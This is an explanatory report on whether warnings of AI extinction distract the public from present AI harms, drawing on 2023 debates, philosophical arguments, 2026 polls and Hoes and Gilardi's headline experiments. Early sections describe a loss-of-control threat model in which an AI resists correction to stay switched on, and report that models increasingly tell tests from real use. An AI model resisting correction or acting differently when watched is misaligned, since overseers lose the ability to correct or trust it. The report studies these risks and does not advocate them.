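# Can the public take catastrophic AI risk and present AI harms seriously at the same time?

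## What are the two kinds of AI risk, and why are they said to compete?

Public debate usually sorts the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into two kinds. Present harms are damage that AI systems already do or contribute to, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, job losses and harm to children. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes death or loss of human control on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because it acts on its own. Its most extreme form is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, some researchers and journalists have argued that warnings of catastrophe draw public concern and government effort away from present harms. Others reply that people can and should take both seriously.

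### What belongs to each kind

For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 independent experts reviewed evidence published before December 2025. They considered some harms well documented, including scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. The evidence on jobs was weaker. They found no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

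The same experts covered two dangers that count as catastrophic risks. One is that AI could help people make biological weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice do this. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The experts judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause this, though developers were making them better at working autonomously, and it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

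*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats misuse and loss of control as separate pathways. Misuse requires a person with a harmful aim and a capable tool. The paper cites researchers who had a system designed to find medicines generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Loss of control can happen without a malicious person, if developers fail to specify exactly what they want and the system pursues something else, resisting correction because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. This scenario usually assumes AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most tasks, which misuse does not require. Someone can therefore find one believable and the other absurd, a difference that a survey question about "AI disaster" would hide. Misuse can also be a present harm as well as a catastrophic risk, since a person who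 makes a deepfake is misusing AI too.

There is no agreed threshold at which harm becomes catastrophic, but California's legislators set one in SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk under the law means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. An event of that size would fall far short of extinction, yet Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

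### How the two became rivals in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers, who worked on AI's effects on society, objected that the letter ignored damage the industry was already doing (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary*). Tension between the two groups was already several years old, but press coverage and a series of open letters made it public.

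Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not call for neglecting present harms, and the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the negative effects that people were already feeling. But extinction was the only AI risk named in the statement, and critics responded to that wording. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They said that if the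 industry leaders who signed really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should shut down their data centres at once.

In June the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that the doomsday story lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities go unheard.

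Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender went further in a *Scientific American* essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they listed were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They argued that companies used talk of extinction to misdirect regulators, and that the research behind it was too poor to be called research. The magazine later printed the essay as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

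Some writers refused from the start to choose between the two kinds of risk. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in *TIME*, argued that the larger danger was no reason to stop discussing present harms. This is an example of both/and framing, communication that presents catastrophic risk and present harms together and asks the audience to take both seriously. The dispute continued in September 2026, when Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick made a related complaint in November, which Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

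### The distraction hypothesis

These critics share the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk reduces concern about present harms or action on them. As an argument, it needs three premises.

1. Talk of existential risk leads people and institutions to give catastrophic risk more of their concern, time or money.
2. They have only so much to give, so the increase comes at the expense of present harms.
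3. When present harms receive less, governments and companies do less to prevent them.

It follows that talk of existential risk leaves people less protected against the harm AI is already doing. Critics tend to recommend talking about extinction less, but that recommendation also assumes that the lost protection matters more than whatever the talk does to avert a catastrophe.

The second premise can mean two different things, depending on whose attention is limited. One version is about individuals. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) puts it this way: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Supposedly, a biased hiring tool seems trivial by contrast with annihilation. A psychologist can test this by showing people warnings of extinction and then asking them about bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract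 from its immediate harms* and found no consistent sign of this effect.

The other version concerns newspapers, funders and governments, and does not depend on any change in how the public feels. Front pages, foundation budgets and parliamentary hearing days are all limited. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers on social harms have long complained that money and official attention have gone to existential risk instead, though people on the other side dispute this imbalance. When Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from the press, every effect they listed was institutional: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debate while urging self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians drafting laws for it. They thought most of these links were unproven.

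Critics often treat distracting the public and distracting institutions as the same thing. Hanna and Bender warn both the public and regulatory agencies against falling for the manoeuvre, as though it would affect both in the same way. But either could be distracted without the other. Citizens could go on worrying about biased policing while their legislature spends its session on extinction, and a regulator could go on enforcing the law after the public had lost interest in bias. So an experiment on individuals, however good, cannot show whether institutions are being distracted.

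### How likely must a danger be before it deserves discussion?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) challenges the *Nature* editorial by asking what would justify ignoring extinction risk. He leaves aside whether talking about it distracts anyone. The title is his slogan for a rule of risk management: the worse a potential failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price gives no formula, but expected deaths can illustrate the rule. Suppose a society ignores a danger only when its probability, multiplied by the deaths it would cause, falls below some fixed level. To be ignored, a danger to eight billion people would then have to be about a billion times less likely than a danger to a crew of seven.

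Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the shuttle's rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100. For AI that might end the human species, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk.

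The burden of proof is therefore uneven, as it is in a criminal court, where the prosecution bears the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is so bad. People who want the danger discussed need only show that it is not negligible, while those who want it dropped need to be nearly certain. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have been that certain when they dismissed "fearmongering narratives", because leading scientists in the field disagree.

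One objection is that the rule would let anyone halt anything by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price concedes the point in general but replies that the probabilities suggested for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. Nobody can check such an estimate against past cases, but there were no large statistical trials for *Challenger* either, and Price thinks decision-makers must often work with rough expert judgement.

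The argument that extinction deserves discussion seems sound to me, but it does not settle how to divide a fixed budget. It also does not refute the demand by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan that a priority be urgent, because a danger can be worth taking seriously without being worth putting first. Nor does it address the factual claim that discussing extinction takes attention or resources away from present harms, which could be true even if extinction deserves discussion. Price's answer to limited resources is to study both kinds of risk together.

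### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also signed the extinction statement, disputes the assumption behind all of this, that the two kinds of risk can be told apart. People usually picture decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Kasirzadeh adds accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Minor emissions of greenhouse gases add up to a serious problem in a similar way.

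A thought experiment set in 2040 shows how this might happen. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public argument nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them together to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another worse. A failure in one system spreads to those that depend on it, feedback enlarges it, and past a certain threshold a modest shock does damage it could not have done before.

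The scenario shows that such a path is coherent, but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds lie and grants that not every social harm has existential implications. Still, if the accumulative view is even partly right, a regulator who curbs deepfakes is also reducing existential risk. That somewhat weakens the second premise of the distraction argument, because the same effort addresses both kinds of risk. On the decisive view, the two remain separate, since correcting a biased hiring tool does nothing to stop a novice with a pathogen. California's definition excludes gradual collapse because it refers to a "single incident".

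Timing doesn't separate the two kinds of risk either. Bristow and colleagues point out that "short term" is a poor name for bias and inequality, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and "long term" is a poor name for failures of control that could do serious damage within a decade.

### Worry, attention, priority and action

A study of distraction can measure at least four things under the word "concern". Worry is how troubled a person feels about a threat. Researchers often estimate it from ratings of how likely or severe the threat is, though people can think an outcome is probable without worrying about it. Attention is the time, space or thought that a reader or newsroom, for example, gives a threat. Priority is how someone ranks the threat against others. Action is what a person or institution does about it, from signing a petition to passing a law. Hoes and Gilardi's three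 studies included questions related to several of these, covering likelihood and impact, the importance of other social issues, and whether respondents would sign a petition for responsible AI development.

The four can differ within one person. A mother may worry about both extinction and deepfakes of her daughter, read mostly about extinction because her newspaper covers it, put deepfakes first when a pollster asks what the government should tackle, and sign no petitions. A pollster who asked only for the ranking would learn little about how worried she is. Rankings also build in a trade-off that ratings do not, because when one threat moves up the list another must move down, even if she has become more worried about both.

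## Do people worry about both kinds of risk, and do they tell them apart?

In the autumn of 2026, pollsters mostly asked Americans to rate their worries about AI, so respondents could report concern about both extinction and jobs without choosing between them. Majorities reported each concern. But these results do not show that the same people hold both worries, or that they have different dangers in mind when they answer.

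### The polls of autumn 2026

The polling followed a burst of public warnings. In the second week of September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". At about the same time, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it.

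Within days, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *Politico*, from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of humanity's death believed what they were saying, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing. A minority therefore seems to share some version of Hanna and Bender's suspicion about the industry's motives.

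CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They also worried that AI might take jobs, but were optimistic about the scientific advances it could bring.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the most useful results for comparing the two kinds of risk. Of the American adults polled, 73% were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Asked about daily life, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm. The 53% is only a rough measure of worry about present harms, because respondents were predicting AI's overall effect. A father who fears deepfakes of his children may still expect AI to do him more good than harm.

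A week later, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research released a poll on what the government should do about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. Asking what is important for the government to do comes closer to measuring people's priorities than asking what worries them, though respondents could give high ratings to as many aims as they liked.

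British results look similar. In December 2025, YouGov, a polling firm, found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (May 2026) found that seven in 10 respondents were worried about AI's economic impacts and six in 10 thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. A government survey, DSIT's *Public Engagement Survey* (2026), found that 74% were concerned that AI might produce inaccurate information. After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was still growing.

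### How many people hold both views?

Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents are concerned about human survival and 53% expect more harm than good in daily life. These figures only narrow the share who hold both views to between 26% and 53%. Of every 100 respondents, 27 are unconcerned about survival or gave no answer. Even if all 27 are among the 53 who expect more harm than good, the other 26 must hold both views. At most, all 53 do. In general, the smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, or zero if that is negative, and the largest is the smaller percentage.

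If the two views were unrelated, 73% of the 53%, or 39% of everyone, would hold both. A smaller overlap would mean that people who hold one view are less likely than others to hold the other, as one might expect if worries crowded each other out. A larger overlap would mean that the views tend to go together. Quinnipiac's percentages are compatible with either.

The same arithmetic is more informative when the percentages are higher. In February and March 2026, a YouGov survey asked 2,177 American adults about technology as a whole rather than AI specifically. It found that 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

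| Pair of answers | Share giving each | Smallest overlap | Overlap if unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten human survival; AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% and 53% | 26% | 39% | 53% |
| A technology will end the human race; technology's effect on misinformation (YouGov) | 41% and 84% | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Government should keep AI under human control; government should protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders) | about 80% each | about 60% | about 64% | about 80% |

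In the YouGov survey, 41% of respondents feared the end of humanity, and at least six in 10 of them (25% of all respondents) must also have worried about misinformation. At least roughly 60% of Americans think the government should treat both human control and workers' protection as highly important, which is the best evidence in these polls that a majority takes more than one AI danger seriously at once.

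This evidence would be stronger if "human control" clearly meant preventing a catastrophe. Some of the eight in 10 may have been thinking of ordinary decisions, such as a manager checking a hiring decision, because people want human control over those too. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in 10 Americans would let AI make the final call on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision.

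A cross-tabulation of respondents' answers on catastrophic risk and present harms would settle the question, but pollsters seldom publish one. The nearest is from The Argument, an American magazine, which surveyed 3,008 voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely, and about nine in 10 of those people (25% of all voters surveyed) did not rank AI among their top issues. This result compares a belief about likelihood with a ranking of issues, so it doesn't show how many of them also worried about bias or jobs. It does show that a person's belief about extinction is a poor guide to how they rank political issues.

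### Do people treat the dangers as different?

In YouGov's technology survey, 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation and 41% about the end of humanity, on the same scale from very concerned to not at all concerned. At least 43% must therefore have been concerned about misinformation without saying the same about the end of humanity, which is evidence that many people distinguish between dangers. Respondents who disliked technology in general and gave the same answer to every question could not have produced this gap.

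*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports how American voters and AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. Both groups considered existential dangers, such as the collapse of civilisation, much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as instability or lost privacy, but much more damaging if they happened. Voters thought existential dangers more likely than the experts did. People can therefore be very concerned about extinction without believing it will probably happen, because the loss would be so large. This is close to the reasoning behind Price's rule.

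People also distinguish between misuse and AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse. The poll doesn't show that they were "much" more worried, because it didn't measure the size of the difference, and the 52% would include anyone who was terrified of both but slightly more worried about misuse.

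Misuse ranges from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, so the 52% does not mean that most people put present harms ahead of catastrophic risk. Communicators would be wrong to read it as public opposition to talking about extinction.

Studies using quite different methods have found that people worry a good deal about misuse, so the finding seems well established. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), participants evaluated 71 statements about AI and gave the highest risk rating to the statement that criminals misuse it. AI supervising private life and AI determining warfare came very close behind. People also distinguish among the concerns that worry them less. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, compared 16 concerns about AI and found that people worried significantly less about the possible suffering of AI systems than about any of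 the other 15.

### Have the two worries risen together?

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April of that year, shortly after the letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults. The two most concerned answers drew 19% and 27%, or 46% together. By November, after the extinction statement and months of press coverage, the combined figure was 43% in a smaller sample of 1,989 (YouGov, 2023), so the share of Americans worried about extinction was no larger after that summer's warnings than before them.

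The change since then has been among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The worry is now much more common among liberals, although it was slightly more common among conservatives in 2023.

If worry about extinction had displaced other concerns, people should have become less worried about daily life and work as they became more worried about extinction, unless something else was increasing those everyday worries. Several pollsters, including Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup (2026), have asked relevant questions more than once. Quinnipiac's earlier figures come from Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

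| View | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% in December 2022; 52% in August 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% in August 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Bloomberg; Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025; 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
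| AI does more harm than good, adults under 30 (Gallup) | 30% in 2023; 36% in 2025 | 47% in 2026 |

None of these measures has fallen appreciably. Pessimism about jobs rose, and so did the expectation of harm in daily life. That expectation was already at 55% six months before the September warnings and was at 53% just after them, which Quinnipiac treated as little changed. Concern about ordinary life therefore did not collapse when the warnings came, but comparing two dates cannot show whether it would have risen further if nobody had mentioned extinction.

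The measures have not risen at the same times either. Pew's balance of concern and excitement about AI jumped 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, became widely known and the open letters appeared. It has barely moved in the three years since, while liberals grew far more worried about extinction and more Americans came to expect job losses.

A tracker that used the same ideological groups and the same wording for both kinds of risk would show whether liberals have also grown more worried about bias, jobs and children's safety while conservatives have not. But comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. The closest data, from Rutgers, cover parties instead of ideological groups and confidence in AI instead of worry about each risk. Between late 2024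 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, leaving the overall level at 46%. Democrats seem to have become more negative about AI generally, and their fear of extinction may be part of that. Republicans fit this pattern less well, because their confidence grew but conservatives became no less worried about the end of humanity.

### How partisan is the worry?

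Two polls from 2026 give very different impressions of the party divide over AI risk. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

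The thresholds explain much of this. Nearly everyone in both parties says AI carries some risk, but the parties disagree about how serious it is. *Politico*'s poll falls in between. In that poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of people who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

Democrats and Republicans differ over present harms too, by amounts that depend on the harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 what impact they expected AI to have over ten years. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected a negative effect on privacy. The figures were 66% and 50% for jobs, and 58% and 37% for the environment. The gap is more than twice as wide for the environment as for privacy, and American parties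 were fighting over the environment long before AI. People's answers evidently reflect older political loyalties as well as opinions of the technology.

### Could it all be one general unease?

A sceptic might say that all these numbers measure the same vague bad feeling about AI, which people report as worry about whichever dangers a pollster lists. Worry about extinction and worry about privacy would then go together because both express that one feeling.

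People's answers about different AI dangers are correlated to some extent. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined eight questions into a single scale of concern, including questions about an AI threatening the respondent's job, an AI recommending cancer treatment, and AI-generated calls tricking people out of their credit card details. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was high at 0.87 out of a maximum of 1.

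But alpha also rises with the number of questions, so it can be high even when the individual answers are only moderately related. If *k* is the number of questions and *r* the average correlation between any two of them, then for questions with equal spread

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With eight questions, an alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation between questions of about 0.46. Squaring that gives the share of variation that two typical concerns have in common, roughly a fifth. The rest comes from differences between the concerns and from careless or inconsistent answers. So a general attitude to AI probably lies behind people's answers, but it would be a poor guide to how worried a particular person is about a particular danger.

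Annenberg's results are also hard to explain by a single general unease about AI. In the spring of 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. In the summer, 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and 6% a positive one. Specific opinions can also change while the general one stays about the same. Between the two waves, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Most respondents took part in both waves, so a different mix of people cannot explain the rise in opposition.

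Differences between AI users and non-users also suggest that people tell the two risks apart. In Annenberg's summer survey, people who had not used AI in the past month were the most negative about its effect on the country, with 54% expecting harm, compared with 29% of heavy users. But in a 2023 YouGov survey, only 37% of people who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. If both answers reflected a single unease about AI, the group more worried on one question should also be more worried on the other. However, the surveys are three years apart, and the people who used AI often in 2023 may differ from those who do now.

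Even so, some people may feel a single, general fear of AI that national averages don't show. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) argues that such averages can hide subgroups whose concerns combine in quite different ways. One person might fear everything about AI while another fears only for their job, and averaging their poll answers would make the public look moderately worried about both kinds of risk.

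### Wording, agreement and science fiction

Survey figures on extinction depend partly on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac's phrase, "could potentially threaten human survival", contains two hedges, and a respondent can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility. *Politico*'s 17% were almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity, which is a weaker belief than that it will. YouGov's question about "the possibility" of human extinction is ambiguous in another way. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could honestly answer "not at all concerned" because extinction is so unlikely, or "very concerned" because it would be so bad.

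People tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, especially reasonable-sounding ones. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the same year, YouGov found that fewer than half of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race. The tendency to agree can explain only part of this gap, because the two questions also measure different things. Someone can agree that a danger should be a global priority without worrying about it.

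An advocacy group can raise the numbers further by naming specific dangers in its question. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, giving developing biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples, and 63% said yes. The question leads respondents, and it also combines mass-casualty weapons with a crime against one person, so nobody can tell which of them the 63% had in mind.

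Questions about daily life are just as sensitive to how they are asked. When Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on people's daily lives, 53% chose more harm than good and 34% chose the reverse. Gallup also lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer in 2026. Another 9% chose more good, so at most 39% chose more harm. Gallup did not limit its question to daily life, but the middle option probably explains much of the difference. Many of Quinnipiac's 53% may think AI does only slightly more harm than good.

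The tendency to agree cannot explain everything, though. In its 2023 survey, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Only one American in 10 was at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and 17% were concerned about none. Most were concerned about some causes but not others, so they were not simply agreeing with every question.

Science fiction may account for some of the worry about AI. In the same survey, 44% of Americans considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. The figure for aliens suggests that some people call anything they can picture "somewhat likely", and films have made both aliens and rebellious machines easy to picture. The 44% for AI is therefore probably too high as a measure of real worry, though nobody knows by how much. Films are unlikely to be the whole source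 of the worry, because in 2023 frequent users of AI, who had the most experience with it, were more worried than people who had never used it.

### What people raise without a list

The simplest way to avoid leading questions is to let people talk. In 2026, YouGov used AI interviewing software to ask more than 1,100 American adults what they would say if they could speak directly to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. The prompt didn't mention any dangers. Some respondents worried about what people might be giving up in exchange for productivity, a concern that questions about extinction or deepfakes would not have revealed.

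In a British version of the exercise, YouGov found that bad actors turning AI against the public was among the most emotionally charged topics. This fits Quinnipiac's finding on misuse, and YouGov's respondents were not asked to choose between two options. One man aged 35 to 44 from the South East of England described how someone could mimic a child's voice to send a parent a false alarm, then said he was also concerned about "the potential loss of control". He raised a present harm and what sounds like a catastrophic risk within two sentences, so concern about one had not stopped him from thinking about the other.

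He is one man, and he did not explain what he thought would escape whose control. The American participants had also chosen to chat with an AI about AI, and YouGov warns that they do not represent the country. Other people focus on a single danger. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press for its October story that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 at all hours.

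## Does hearing about extinction reduce worry about present harms?

Hearing about extinction probably doesn't reduce worry about present harms by much, at least in the short run. In three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made readers think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most of the readers' ratings of present harms stayed about the same or rose slightly. In the second experiment, however, readers of those headlines judged that present harms would have less impact. The third experiment did not replicate this result, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small reduction.

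### How the experiments worked

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited different participants for each study through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

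The design was the same each time. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short lead text. A second group read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it may also have made the warnings less frightening than those people see in tabloids or on social media.

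Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely they thought it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. This wording combines two questions, because someone might be sure that AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen and still doubt that it ever will. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the answers mixed up how probable people thought a problem was with how serious they thought it was.

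For Study 2 they therefore asked separately, on scales from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 kept both questions and measured capability again, on the old five-point scale and on a ten-point one, to allow comparison with Study 1. Its participants rated every statement of each kind, whereas those in the first two studies had rated one of each kind, picked at random.

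These questions all measure beliefs about AI rather than worry, and Hoes and Gilardi infer concern from the answers. The inference is reasonable up to a point. If talk of extinction makes a biased hiring tool seem trivial, readers should answer the impact question by saying that such tools matter less.

### What the existential headlines changed

The table shows the effects Hoes and Gilardi report for people who read the existential headlines. A positive number means the headlines raised the average rating.

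| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
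| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. At a threshold of 0.05, three or four of the 69 tests would come out significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted value accounts for the number of tests.

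As one would expect, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm. The increase was about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in each of two separate studies, and both results hold after the adjustment. The result on the ten-point scale is in the same direction but does not hold after the adjustment.

For present harms, six of the seven estimates are positive, but only the rise in perceived capability in Study 1 is significant after adjustment. It was nearly two-thirds as large as the rise for existential harm. Reading that AI might end humanity seems to have made people somewhat more willing to believe that it could also spread misinformation or take jobs, rather than distracting them from those harms. Study 3 found a weaker rise on the same five-point scale (adjusted P = 0.22), so this spillover is not well established either.

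### The result that points towards distraction

The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The average would fall by that much if 42 of every 100 readers lowered their answer by one point and the rest did not change theirs.

This result deserves more attention than readers might give it because of its adjusted P value of 0.051. The difference between 0.051 and 0.049, which would have met the usual 0.05 threshold, is unimportant. The adjustment is also open to argument, because it raises the P value for the distraction hypothesis to account for every other hypothesis in the study. Study 2 had 27 hypotheses, and its outcomes included feelings towards AI and beliefs in falsehoods that have nothing to do with AI. A reader interested only in distraction could fairly look at the unadjusted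 value, which is below 0.005. But Hoes and Gilardi tested distraction on several outcomes, and someone who picks out the most striking one afterwards will tend to overestimate the effect.

The result also makes psychological sense, because people who compare present harms with extinction should rate the impact of those harms lower, even if they remain just as sure that the harms happen.

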